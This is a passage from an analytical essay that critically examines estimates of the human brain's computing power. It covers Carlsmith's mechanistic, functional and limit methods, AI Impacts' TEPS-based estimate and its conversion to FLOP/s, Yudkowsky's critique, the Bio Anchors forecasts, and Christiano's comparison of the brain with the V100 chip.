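The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, at least roughly, and scales up. Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that it detects edges and motion for a million output fibres, ten times a second, at 100 calculations each time, for a total of 10⁹ calculations per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or energy use, so Carlsmith gets 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain. But the retina does more than Moravec counted, such as anticipating where a moving object is going. Artificial neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells suggest 10¹³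 to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, and so 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. Carlsmith gives these figures little weight because the networks may do much more arithmetic than the job requires.

The limit method uses physics to set a ceiling on the computing power needed to match the brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature, this minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. An ordinary 8-bit operation takes in two numbers and returns one, so it erases at least eight bits. A computer running on the same power could therefore do no more than about 10²¹ such operations per second. The inference from that computer to the brain is weak, because a system can in principle do long calculations while erasing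 very few bits. The brain might therefore do work that would require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s on an ordinary computer. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted, though not all, thought the true requirement was well below the ceiling.

Carlsmith also briefly discusses a method based on the brain's communication, but did not check its results. He finds it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough, and thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough. He puts the chance that a computer needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. These are personal degrees of belief, and he warns that his choice of experts may have favoured low figures.

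### Do the estimates agree?

Much of the spread in the wider literature comes from how much biological detail people want to copy. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated the cost of simulating a brain in real time at different levels of detail:

| What the simulation represents | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
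| The detailed electrical behaviour of neurons | 10²² |
| Concentrations of chemicals in the cells | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random movements of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

Most participants at a workshop on brain emulation expected the necessary level to lie between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵. That range still spans a factor of ten million, and the participants were probably not typical neuroscientists.

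AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports that estimates of the computing power needed to replicate the brain's relevant activities range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOPS. The group had not thoroughly reviewed the literature since 2015, and thought some of the figures were not credible even at first glance. But the estimates would still disagree without the extremes. Carlsmith's plausible range alone covers a factor of 10,000, and its top is below the lowest level the workshop favoured.

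Campbell and Fiske's test of validity was whether methods that are as different as possible give the same answer. Most estimates of the brain's FLOP/s can't provide that evidence, because they use the same method. Carlsmith lists nine authors, from 1989 to 2017, who multiplied a number of synapses by a firing rate and by some unit of computation per spike. Their answers range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷, mainly because their inputs differ. If it is a mistake to count one operation per spike, all nine estimates are wrong. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, even close agreement among them would mostly show reliability rather than validity.

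The functional and limit methods are more independent, but they agree only loosely with the mechanistic one. Functional estimates range from about 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which overlaps with almost any serious proposal. The engineer Eric Drexler, for example, compared AI systems for speech recognition and translation with the fractions of the brain that he thought did similar work, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic capacity. Those fractions are largely guesswork. The limit method gives only an upper bound based on power and temperature, so muscle using 20 watts at the same temperature as the brain would have the same bound.

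Counting spikes has a similar problem with discriminant evidence. In a generalised epileptic seizure, huge numbers of neurons fire rapidly and in step, so more spikes cross synapses even as the person loses consciousness and stops thinking. The count therefore measures how active the neurons are.

The best defence of the estimates is that they don't contradict one another. Someone who simulates proteins to study a drug needs far more computing than someone who only wants a program to do a person's job. And if each figure is an amount that would be enough, rather than the minimum needed, 10¹⁵ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s can both be correct, just as 100,000 bricks and a million bricks can both be enough to build a bridge. On this view, people should look for the lowest well-supported figure and ignore the rest.

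I think this defence succeeds, but it requires giving up the word "equivalent". It also limits how people can use the numbers, because knowing that a computing budget is sufficient doesn't show that a smaller one would fail. Anyone who predicts that machines won't match people until they reach the brain's FLOP/s needs an estimate of the minimum, and none of these methods provides one.

### Trying the methods on a computer chip

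Nobody can check an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s against the true figure, but engineers know the true figure for a chip. Christiano suggested testing methods of measuring FLOP/s on chips. A sound method should give the number of FLOP/s that the chip actually performs. Carlsmith calls this the one-FLOP-per-FLOP criterion.

Counting small parts can badly overestimate a chip's computing power. NVIDIA's V100, a chip for AI work, has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one FLOP for each transistor at each tick and get 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10¹⁴, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Most of those transistors belong to circuits that need thousands of parts to multiply two numbers.

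Simulations of the 6502 chip also use far more computation than the chip itself. One program simulated it transistor by transistor on a computer with a clock roughly a thousand times as fast, yet the simulated chip ran at a thousandth of its normal speed, about a million times slower than the clock speeds alone would suggest.

Synapses may not be like transistors. A synapse may do as much useful work as one addition or several operations, or it may be a small part of a much larger mechanism. If synapses resemble transistors closely enough that the error is as large as it was for the V100, an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s should be reduced to about five billion FLOP/s. There is no particular reason to choose that correction, but neuroscientists can't yet rule it out because they don't know which level of description captures what the brain computes.

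Better recordings may not settle this. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used versions of standard neuroscientific methods to analyse a simulated 6502 chip as if it were an animal's brain. They could observe and alter every part of it, which nobody can do with a living brain. Carlsmith reports that the methods revealed interesting patterns but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. The 6502 is a hard test in one respect, because its design differs greatly from a brain's. But if researchers can't find the adding circuit in a chip with perfect data, they should not be confident that they have found the right unit to count in a brain.

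Even a correct estimate of the hardware needed would cover only part of what a mind requires. When LineShine runs LINPACK, it performs about 2,000 times as many operations per second as Carlsmith thinks are probably enough to match a person, but it is only solving linear equations. Carlsmith always specifies that the computer must also have the right software, and notes that this may be very hard to create.

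The nematode worm *C. elegans* shows how much that condition can matter. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Carlsmith allows at most a million FLOP/s per neuron for firing, so the worm would need about 300 million FLOP/s, far less than an ordinary phone can perform. Yet when he wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one in a wide range of situations, because nobody knew what to compute.

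### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks that estimates of this kind are no use for forecasting AI. He argues this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) through an imaginary conversation with Moravec and others. In his 1988 book, Moravec estimated the brain at 10¹³ operations per second and expected both supercomputers of that speed and human-level AI by about 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed well before 2010, but human-level AI had not arrived by then.

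Yudkowsky's main argument is that brains and computers use computation in very different ways. A brain uses about 20 watts of power, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know something about how bodies and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks that comparing brains and computers by computation looks reasonable only because people know much less about how brains and future AI systems use it. He adds that the amount of computing needed for human-level AI falls as people learn more about how to build it. The brain is one data point, and it comes from evolution, which worked by quite different methods.

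The energy comparison is a good argument against treating the brain's FLOP/s as a target that machines must reach, but a weaker one against treating it as an amount that would be enough. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work in a 2020 forecast of how much computing it would take to train a system with roughly the brain's capacity. Her defenders say the estimate gives a soft upper limit, because once developers can afford a brute-force method, they will use it unless they have already found something cheaper. Yudkowsky replied that this assumes the brute-force method would work, which he doubted.

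Later events have partly supported both sides. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) reports that the forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of "transformative AI" by 2052. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander considers that date about twenty years too late, but argues that the basic approach held up well, because AI did improve mainly through more computing and no completely new method replaced it. He attributes the error mostly to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200 per cent. With corrected inputs, a later version of the model gives 2030.

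That result is only weak evidence for the brain estimate. With the corrected inputs, effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows 10.7-fold each year. At that rate, a thousandfold error in the compute required would move the date by only about three years, so a forecast could get the year nearly right even if its brain estimate were far off.

Another 2026 essay, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, objects to the way Cotra averaged several biological comparisons. One comparison added up the computation in every animal's nervous system over the course of evolution, and more than 90 per cent of it came from nematodes. Alexander says that the highest and lowest comparisons cancel out, leaving a result close to the one based on the human brain alone. The essay replies that a method that produces such an odd comparison gives reason to doubt the others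 too. It also argues that progress sped up partly because developers let models compute for longer before answering, the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind, though Alexander considers it too small to count.

David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's blog, found a more specific problem, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra estimated that the AI methods of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so better algorithms would hardly have changed the estimate, even though it was supposed to represent the state of AI algorithms.

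## Counting the brain's signals as traversed edges

In 2015 AI Impacts estimated the brain's performance without deciding how much arithmetic to count for each spike. It compared the number of spikes crossing synapses each second directly with computers' TEPS scores:

(1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

By this estimate, the brain performs between 18 trillion and 640 trillion TEPS. The top of the range is about 36 times the bottom, mostly because the firing rate alone varies by a factor of 20.

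### Why count signals instead of operations

AI Impacts suspected that communication limits the brain, partly because of how computers scale. A computer with ten times as many processors needs more than ten times as many connections to keep them all in quick contact, so communication becomes a larger burden as machines grow, and the brain is also a very large network. From energy figures that Peter Lennie published in 2003, AI Impacts calculated that at least 10 per cent of the brain's energy goes on communication, and argued that the brain would have evolved to use that energy elsewhere if communication were not valuable.

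That is a fair argument that communication is worth the energy the brain spends on it, but it doesn't show that communication is the main limit. A well-adapted animal would spend energy on everything useful, and a minimum of 10 per cent for communication leaves plenty for other things. AI Impacts also accepted that a machine with a different design might run into a different limit. NVIDIA contrasts "dense" work such as AI training with sparse, irregular work such as graph search, and until recently the largest graph problems ran on conventional processors instead of AI chips. The cost of searching a random graph may therefore be a poor guide to the cost of running an AI system.

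Counting spikes instead of operations avoids the factor of 1 to 100 that Carlsmith had to allow for the arithmetic in each spike. AI Impacts also thought that custom chips could make arithmetic much cheaper, in which case forecasts based on ordinary computers would predict dates that are too late. It expected custom hardware to help communication less, though it had not investigated this.

Finally, AI Impacts wanted a figure that was relatively independent of the existing FLOP/s estimates. The computer side of the comparison is fairly independent because it uses a different benchmark, but the brain side starts from the same synapses and firing rates as many FLOP/s estimates. At one operation per spike, AI Impacts' inputs give 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the same range as its TEPS estimate. If the firing rate is wrong, both estimates are wrong by the same factor. The TEPS figure is more independent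 of Moravec's estimate, which scaled up from the retina.

The agreement between the methods looked encouraging. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015), AI Impacts' announcement of the TEPS estimate, compared the dates when brain-level hardware would cost $100 an hour. Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures put that date either in the past or about four years away, and the TEPS figure put it somewhat later. Grace called them all "pretty close together".

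### Is a spike like a followed edge?

The estimate assumes that following an edge can substitute for a spike. AI Impacts considered whether a spike might carry more information, for instance through its exact timing, and concluded that finer timing adds little. If a neuron can fire in any of 1,000 time slots, the slot it fires in conveys about 10 bits. Doubling the slots to 2,000 adds only one bit. One AI Impacts author expected the difference in information to change the estimate by less than a factor of about two.

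Even if a traversed edge and a signal crossing a synapse carry equal information, they play different roles in their computations. The benchmark gives a program full credit even if it skips many edges, because each vertex needs only one parent. A neuron adds up its inputs, and each synapse has its own strength, so a simulation that dropped most of the spikes would get the wrong answer. The brain's score counts only signals that arrived, so the comparison overstates computers' performance relative to the brain's.

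AI Impacts also left out signals inside neurons. It replied that essentially all long-distance communication runs between neurons, and that long-distance communication is the part that takes so many resources in brains and large computers. Leaving out the internal signals is reasonable for finding a bottleneck, but it makes the estimate too low as a measure of the brain's total communication, as AI Impacts acknowledged.

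The firing rates are also a substitute. Grace explains that researchers had found it too hard to learn how often synapses convey spikes, so the estimate uses how often neurons fire. The two averages can differ, as when one neuron has 9,000 synapses and fires twice a second, while another has 1,000 and fires once every ten seconds. The average neuron then fires 1.05 times a second, but the average synapse carries 1.81 spikes a second. AI Impacts assumed that such differences roughly cancel out across the brain, and said that someone should check. It made a similar assumption about the brain using some connections more than others, because it knew of no particular reason to expect this to matter.

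### Are the graphs alike?

Each vertex in the benchmark's graphs has 32 links on average, while a neuron has about 3,600 to 6,400, counting both incoming and outgoing synapses. AI Impacts argued that the number of links per vertex matters much less than the total number of links and how often signals use them. For example, ten connected vertices with ten links each behave much like a single vertex with about ninety. It also noted that random graphs should be especially hard to search, so the brain's many local connections might make its graph easier to search.

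The merging argument works, but it makes the brain larger than the largest benchmark graph of 2014. Matching one neuron's links takes between 120 and 210 merged benchmark vertices, so the brain's 100 billion neurons correspond to roughly 12 to 21 trillion vertices, five to ten times as many as the 2014 graph's 2.2 trillion. The graph Fugaku searched on Graph 500's June 2025 list is still smaller than that, with 8.8 trillion vertices. AI Impacts described the brain as twenty times smaller than the 2014 graph because it compared the number of neurons directly with the number of vertices.

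AI Impacts expected graph size to have little effect on TEPS, because the work per edge should grow only with the logarithm of the number of edges. For a graph 16 times as large, going from about 1 billion edges to 17 billion, that implies a slowdown of around 13 per cent. Graph 500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by energy efficiency, has two entries for what appears to be the same IBM server with the same graphics chip. The entries record 204 billion TEPS on the smaller graph and 41.7 billion on the larger one, a fivefold drop. The larger graph probably didn't fit in the graphics chip's own memory. Supercomputers may behave differently from this one server, but a TEPS score clearly can depend heavily on the size of the graph.

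### The brain never takes the test

A computer with a given TEPS score can store many different graphs and search any of them. AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how to use a brain so flexibly. The brain has only its own graph and can't load another to search. It gets a score because an observer decides to count spikes crossing synapses as traversed edges.

Counting signals as traversed edges would give a computer a far higher score than it gets on the benchmark. If only one in a hundred of the V100 chip's 20 billion transistors passed a signal to another at each of its billion clock ticks a second, the chip would score 2 × 10¹⁷ TEPS. A machine with a V100 on Graph 500's efficiency list scored 3.2 × 10¹¹, about 600,000 times lower. The brain's score counts signals between its parts in this way, whereas computers are scored on the searches they finish. A person tracing links between names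 on paper, the closest a human can come to taking the test, might manage one edge a second.

### A floor for one kind of simulation

AI Impacts offers a more modest reading that avoids most of these problems. If 18 trillion spikes cross synapses in the brain each second, a computer simulating every connection between neurons and every spike in real time has to apply that many spikes to simulated synapses each second. The estimate is then a lower bound on the communication that such a simulation requires, whether or not the brain is running a benchmark.

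If the estimate is read as a lower bound, some of its assumptions cannot make it too high. Leaving out signals inside neurons is one of these, because those signals would only add to the work. Overestimating the firing rate would make the bound too high, so the lowest rate in the range is the safest to use.

The floor applies only to the number of synapses the computer must update. The number of messages between processors could be much smaller. If a neuron connects to 500 others stored on the same processor, the simulator can send one message there and let that processor update all 500 synapses. Reaching 18 trillion TEPS on the benchmark doesn't prove that a machine can update that many synapses per second, because the benchmark counts skipped edges as traversed. The floor also doesn't apply to a program that matches human abilities without simulating neurons.

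### What Sequoia showed

When AI Impacts published its estimate, two supercomputers, the K computer in Japan and Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, already had scores within the range it gave for the brain. Sequoia, the faster of the two, had scored about 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS on the November 2014 list. Grace concluded that the brain was between one and thirty times as powerful as Sequoia.

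If the brain's true figure is near the bottom of the range, Sequoia shows that brain-level TEPS is not enough for human-level ability, because Sequoia could not do what a person can. If the true figure is near the top, someone could still argue that Sequoia was too slow, but running the same graph search thirty times as fast would only finish it sooner. Whatever the brain's figure is, a system must also do something useful with its signals.

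AI Impacts concluded that if communication is the main bottleneck, both for brains and for hardware that does the same job, then existing machines could probably perform at the brain's level, or at least at a thirtieth of it. Sequoia's score does not refute this conditional claim, and neither does its failure to think. A machine like Sequoia might have been fast enough to run human-level software, but nobody had written any.

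Researchers did use Sequoia for a simulation closer to the one the lower bound describes. Wong, Preissl and colleagues report in *10¹⁴* that they simulated 530 billion neurons and 1.37 × 10¹⁴ synapses on it, somewhat fewer synapses than AI Impacts' lower count for the brain. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so one simulated second took nearly 26 minutes. Each neuron had only about 260 synapses. The neurons were also simplified mathematical versions, designed to get the most function from the fewest resources, according to Engadget's *IBM supercomputer simulates 530 billion neurons and a whole lot of synapses* (2012).

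If each simulated neuron fired ten times per simulated second, well above AI Impacts' range for real neurons, Sequoia was applying about 9 × 10¹¹ spikes to synapses per second of real time. That is less than a twentieth of its 2014 TEPS score. The comparison is a little unfair, because the simulator also had to update the neurons, and Sequoia's TEPS score was lower in 2012 than in 2014. Still, a TEPS score within the brain's range did not come close to guaranteeing a real-time simulation, even with very simple neurons.

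### The forecast of 2015

AI Impacts also used Sequoia to predict when brain-level TEPS would become cheap. AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* spread the machine's reported price of $250 million over five years, or $5,704 an hour, and added about $395 an hour for electricity. It then divided the total by Sequoia's score to get $0.26 an hour for each GTEPS (a billion TEPS). The estimate left out staff, buildings and software. Four other supercomputers came to between $0.09 and $1.13 after an adjustment for processors idle during the test, and an iPad 3 also came to $0.26.

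At Sequoia's price, the brain's performance would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts asked when it would cost $100 an hour, to compete with a well-paid person. It assumed that TEPS per dollar would grow tenfold every four years:

years to wait = 4 × log₁₀(current hourly price ÷ $100)

This gives 6.7 years for the low estimate and 12.9 for the high one. The published forecast was seven to fourteen years, or roughly 2022 to 2029, and AI Impacts called it highly uncertain. The growth rate was its weakest part. The benchmark was five years old, and the top score had risen about 3,000-fold in the first two years, partly because people were entering machines that already existed. AI Impacts therefore used the long-run growth rate of FLOPS per dollar instead, so the forecast depends on FLOPS more than the estimate was meant to.

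The leading machine on the November 2025 list used 8,192 NVIDIA H100 chips to reach 410 trillion TEPS, which is within the brain's range but below the top. Its cost depends on how one pays for the chips. Educative's *The hidden economics of AI inference at production scale* gives Amazon's on-demand price for eight H100s as $55.04 an hour, or $6.88 each. The table also shows a cheaper rental at an assumed $2 per chip an hour, and a purchase at an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the servers and networking, spread over five years as AI Impacts did for Sequoia.

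| Basis | Per GTEPS for an hour | Brain at 18 trillion TEPS, per hour | Brain at 640 trillion TEPS, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, in 2015 | $0.26 | $4,700 | $170,000 |
| Forecast trend, by November 2025 | $0.0006 | $11 | $390 |
| H100s at Amazon's price | $0.14 | $2,500 | $88,000 |
| H100s at $2 an hour | $0.04 | $720 | $26,000 |
| H100s bought for $50,000, before electricity | $0.02 | $410 | $15,000 |

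The price fell by a factor of between 2 and 11 in ten and a half years, while the assumed trend implied a factor of about 400. The low estimate should have reached $100 an hour in 2022, but by late 2025 it had not on any of these bases. For the high estimate to reach $100 an hour by 2029, the price would have to fall about 150-fold from even the cheapest basis. These figures are not a firm minimum, because some other machine may produce TEPS more cheaply than the record holder.

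Software also complicates any price trend. In June 2025, a cluster of 4,096 H100s in the same Dallas data centre scored 127 trillion TEPS, according to Graph 500. Five months later, the record run used twice as many chips of the same type and scored more than three times as much, on a graph twice the size. NVIDIA credits a redesigned system that lets its graphics chips exchange messages without going through the conventional processors.

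On small graphs, the low end of the forecast has probably come true already. According to Graph 500, a single server at Hunan University scored 1.8 trillion TEPS while using 83 watts. The scores of ten such servers would add up to the low estimate for the brain, and the ten would cost less than $100 an hour over five years unless each cost more than about $440,000. But that server searched a graph with only about a billion edges, and the brain has at least 180 trillion synapses. AI Impacts was interested in systems roughly as large as the brain, so the ten servers don't qualify, though you couldn't tell that from their TEPS scores.

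## Converting one measure into another with ratios taken from computers

AI Impacts scored the brain in TEPS, but most other estimates of the brain, and most figures for AI hardware, are in FLOP/s. To make them comparable, it converted its score into FLOP/s, using the ratio between the two measures in eight supercomputers. Anyone who uses the result to compare minds with machines relies on four premises:

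1. The brain performs between 18 trillion and 640 trillion TEPS.
2. In computers, TEPS and FLOP/s stand in a fairly fixed ratio.
3. The brain has the same ratio.
4. The resulting number of FLOP/s shows something about how well the brain can think.

AI Impacts states the third premise only as a condition, and adds, "We have not investigated how similar this ratio is likely to be." The first premise also has problems, but even with a perfect count of the brain's signals, the other three premises would still need support.

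### The arithmetic

The ratio is in GTEPS (billions of TEPS) per TFLOPS (trillions of FLOP/s). Across the eight machines its median was 1.9 and its mean 1.7. Dividing the low estimate for the brain, 18,000 GTEPS, by the median gives about 9,500 TFLOPS, or 9.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| Ratio used | Brain at 18 trillion TEPS | Brain at 640 trillion TEPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (median) | 9.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
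| 1.7 (mean) | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 3.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |

AI Impacts gives a conversion ratio of 1.7 in its text but divides by 1.9 in its footnote. The choice changes the result by only 12 per cent, which is minor because the top of the TEPS range is 36 times the bottom. With either ratio, the estimate for the brain is roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

A machine with 1.9 GTEPS per TFLOPS can do about 530 floating-point operations in the time it takes to follow one edge, and one with 1.7 can do about 590. Since AI Impacts counts one edge for each spike at a synapse, its conversion assumes that each such spike is worth 530 to 590 operations. Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100, based on models of what synapses do. AI Impacts had chosen TEPS partly because nobody knows how much arithmetic a spike is worth, but its conversion uses a value for this that comes entirely from supercomputers.

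### The eight supercomputers

AI Impacts took the top eight machines on the Graph 500 and looked up their LINPACK scores on the TOP500, where all eight also appeared. Many of them had run the graph search on only some of their cores (the separate processing units within their chips). AI Impacts therefore reduced their LINPACK scores to match:

scaled FLOPS = LINPACK score × (cores used for the graph search ÷ cores used for LINPACK)

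This adjustment can be large. China's Tianhe-2 used only 6 per cent of its cores for the graph search, so scaling up to all its cores raised its ratio more than fifteenfold.

After scaling, the machines achieved about 1 to 2 GTEPS per TFLOPS. The variance was 0.14, so the standard deviation was about 0.37, or roughly a fifth of the mean. As a rough check at the other end of the scale, AI Impacts found 10⁹ TEPS and 10¹² FLOPS for an NVIDIA Kepler graphics chip, which is 1 GTEPS per TFLOPS.

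AI Impacts noted that it had not thoroughly checked whether FLOPS rise in proportion to the number of cores, though the first page of the TOP500 suggested that they roughly do. It also noted that the ratio might be different for larger or smaller computers, and that choosing machines from the top of the Graph 500 might have biased the result slightly, since those machines are unusually good at following edges.

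A more serious problem is that many of the machines were alike. AI Impacts notes on the same page that one design, IBM's Blue Gene/Q, dominated the top of the list. Machines built from the same parts should have similar ratios, so their agreement doesn't show that different designs would agree.

Some of the scores may not be separate measurements. Graph 500 lists five Blue Gene/Qs of the same size, at sites in France, Britain and Australia, with identical scores of 1,427 GTEPS and identical graph construction times of 1,348 seconds. The most likely explanation is that one run supplied all five entries. One of the five, Blue Joule, was among the eight computers AI Impacts used.

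### The ratio in 2025

Seven machines with very different designs appear on both the June 2025 Graph 500 list and the TOP500 list from the same month (TOP500, 2025). The table applies AI Impacts' method to them. Its last column shows what the brain's FLOP/s would be if it had each machine's ratio.

| Machine | GTEPS | Scaled TFLOPS | GTEPS per TFLOPS | Brain, in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku | 204,068 | 422,800 | 0.48 | 3.7 × 10¹⁶ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
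| Eos | 39,085 | 121,400 | 0.32 | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ to 2.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Sunway TaihuLight | 23,756 | 92,600 | 0.26 | 7.0 × 10¹⁶ to 2.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| TSUBAME4.0 | 5,362 | 21,100 | 0.25 | 7.1 × 10¹⁶ to 2.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| MareNostrum 5 ACC | 15,737 | 175,300 | 0.090 | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ to 7.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Aurora | 69,373 | 1,012,000 | 0.069 | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ to 9.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Frontier | 29,655 | 1,302,800 | 0.023 | 7.9 × 10¹⁷ to 2.8 × 10¹⁹ |

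The Graph 500 reports more cores for MareNostrum and Aurora than the TOP500 does, apparently because the two lists count cores differently, so the table uses both machines' full LINPACK scores.

The second premise does not hold for these machines. Fugaku's ratio is 21 times Frontier's but still less than a third of the mean that AI Impacts found. Converting with the lowest and highest ratios gives a range for the brain of 3.7 × 10¹⁶ to 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The top of that range is about 750 times the bottom, instead of 36 times.

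An outdated ratio can also reverse a comparison. Frontier's full LINPACK score is 1.35 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is between 4 and 140 times the brain's converted figure. Compared directly in TEPS, Frontier's score is between about 0.05 and 1.6 times the brain's. Both comparisons use the same machine and spike count, but the results differ because Frontier can do far more arithmetic for each edge it follows than the machines of 2014 could.

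Some of the differences between machines come from their programs. Eos and the machine that set the Graph 500 record in November 2025 both use NVIDIA's H100 chip. Eos reached about 12 GTEPS per chip, while the record NVIDIA announced, 410 trillion TEPS, works out at 50. If the record machine's chips ran LINPACK as fast as those in Eos, its ratio would be about 1.4, not far below the old mean. That would mean the ratio can more than quadruple without any change of chip, so a value near the old mean would not show that the old constant had recovered.

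Fugaku's score also rose without any new hardware. Between an earlier edition of Graph 500 and June 2025, it rose by 47 per cent from 138,867 GTEPS on the same 152,064 nodes (a node is a unit with its own processors and memory). AI Impacts had noticed that Sequoia and Mira, two of its eight machines, scored lower in June 2012 than they did later, and suggested that people had since written better software for the test. Software may also explain Frontier's very low ratio, because the Graph 500 describes Frontier's program as a derivative of the one for Fugaku, which has quite different chips.

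The size of the machine also affects the ratio. Wisteria, a smaller Japanese computer with the same processors and network as Fugaku, has 7,680 nodes and scores 2.1 GTEPS per node. Fugaku has about 20 times as many nodes and scores 1.3 GTEPS per node. LINPACK speed per node usually falls less as machines grow, so the ratio tends to be lower in larger machines. AI Impacts was right to warn that the ratio might vary with computing power, and nobody knows what size of machine a brain should be compared to.

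The ratio also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Frontier scores about eight times as high at mixed precision as on 64-bit LINPACK. Using that score in the ratio would raise the top of the brain's range to 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A reader commenting on one of the AI Impacts articles suggested that the brain might be closer to an 8-bit processor than a 64-bit one. If so, a ratio based on LINPACK is in the wrong units for the brain.

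### Christiano's case for comparing brains with chips

Communication may still be evidence about computation. Carlsmith's report for Coefficient Giving describes a more careful argument by Paul Christiano that doesn't need a universal constant. Suppose two computers perform about equally well on one important dimension, such as communication, and nobody can measure the other dimension in one of them. Other things being equal, the best central estimate is that they are about equal on that dimension too. Performance on the known dimension is evidence of the designer's skill, and the same designer presumably worked on the rest. In Carlsmith's analogy, if Bob's cheesecake crusts are about as good as Maria's, his fillings probably are too.

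Christiano applied this to the brain and NVIDIA's V100 chip. He estimated that a spike carries about 10 bits. If 100 billion neurons each fire about once a second, they send roughly 10¹¹ bytes a second, which matches his figure for communication over short distances. His figure for communication across the whole brain was 10⁹ bytes a second. The V100 moves 10 times as much data as the brain over short distances and 300 times as much over long ones. It performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so on this evidence the brain should perform about the same number or fewer.

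That is 100 to 3,000 times lower than AI Impacts' converted figures, although both methods start from the brain's communication. One reason for the gap is that Christiano, in the figure for short distances, counts the information in each spike once, when the neuron sends it, while AI Impacts counts the spike again at every synapse it reaches, which it estimates at 1,800 to 3,200 per neuron. Either count could be right for some purpose, but the choice between them affects the result more than anything about how the brain computes.

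Carlsmith thought a full version of the argument should include every property people can compare, and he added memory and power to the list. The table extends his comparison by calculating what the brain's FLOP/s would be if they were strictly proportional to each property, which Carlsmith did not do.

| Property | V100 | Brain | Brain's FLOP/s, in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication, short distance | 10¹² bytes/s | 10¹¹ bytes/s | 10¹³ |
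| Communication, long distance | 3 × 10¹¹ bytes/s | 10⁹ bytes/s | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Memory | 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Power | 300 watts | 20 watts | 7 × 10¹² |

The memory figure treats each synapse as storing about one byte. At that rate, matching the storage of the brain's synapses would take between 3,000 and 30,000 V100s, which together would perform far more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The results differ by a factor of up to ten million, so the V100 and the brain are clearly each much better than the other at something, rather than products of similar skill with small differences. Christiano's argument still has some force for someone who knows nothing else about the two systems, but people know quite a lot about both.

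### Trading communication against computation

The ratio of communication to computation might also be similar in brains and computers because both are shaped by the same design problem. Evolution had to divide a brain's limited energy and space between sending signals and processing them, and engineers divide a budget in much the same way. Too little communication leaves arithmetic units idle, and too little arithmetic makes moving data less useful. If there is a best balance, good designs of both kinds should come close to it.

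Christiano's version of this idea calls for a production function, the name economists give to a formula that relates inputs to output. Here the inputs are computation and communication, and the output is performance on some task. A standard function from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function, gives a simple illustration:

performance = *C*ᵃ × *T*ᵇ

*C* is the system's FLOP/s and *T* its TEPS. The exponents *a* and *b* describe how much the task benefits from more of each. Let *p* be the cost in energy of one unit of FLOP/s and *q* the cost of one unit of TEPS. For a fixed energy budget, performance is highest when the last joule spent on arithmetic helps exactly as much as the last joule spent on communication. That happens when

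*T* ÷ *C* = (*b* ÷ *a*) × (*p* ÷ *q*)

Suppose a task benefits equally from TEPS and FLOP/s, and following an edge uses 500 times as much energy as one operation. The best design then has 1 TEPS for every 500 FLOP/s, which is 2 GTEPS per TFLOPS, close to what AI Impacts found. Suppose also that in a brain, passing on a spike uses only as much energy as the equivalent of one operation. The best ratio there is one to one, and a brain with 18 trillion TEPS would have only 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The two ratios differ by a factor of 500 even though both systems are perfectly designed for the same task.

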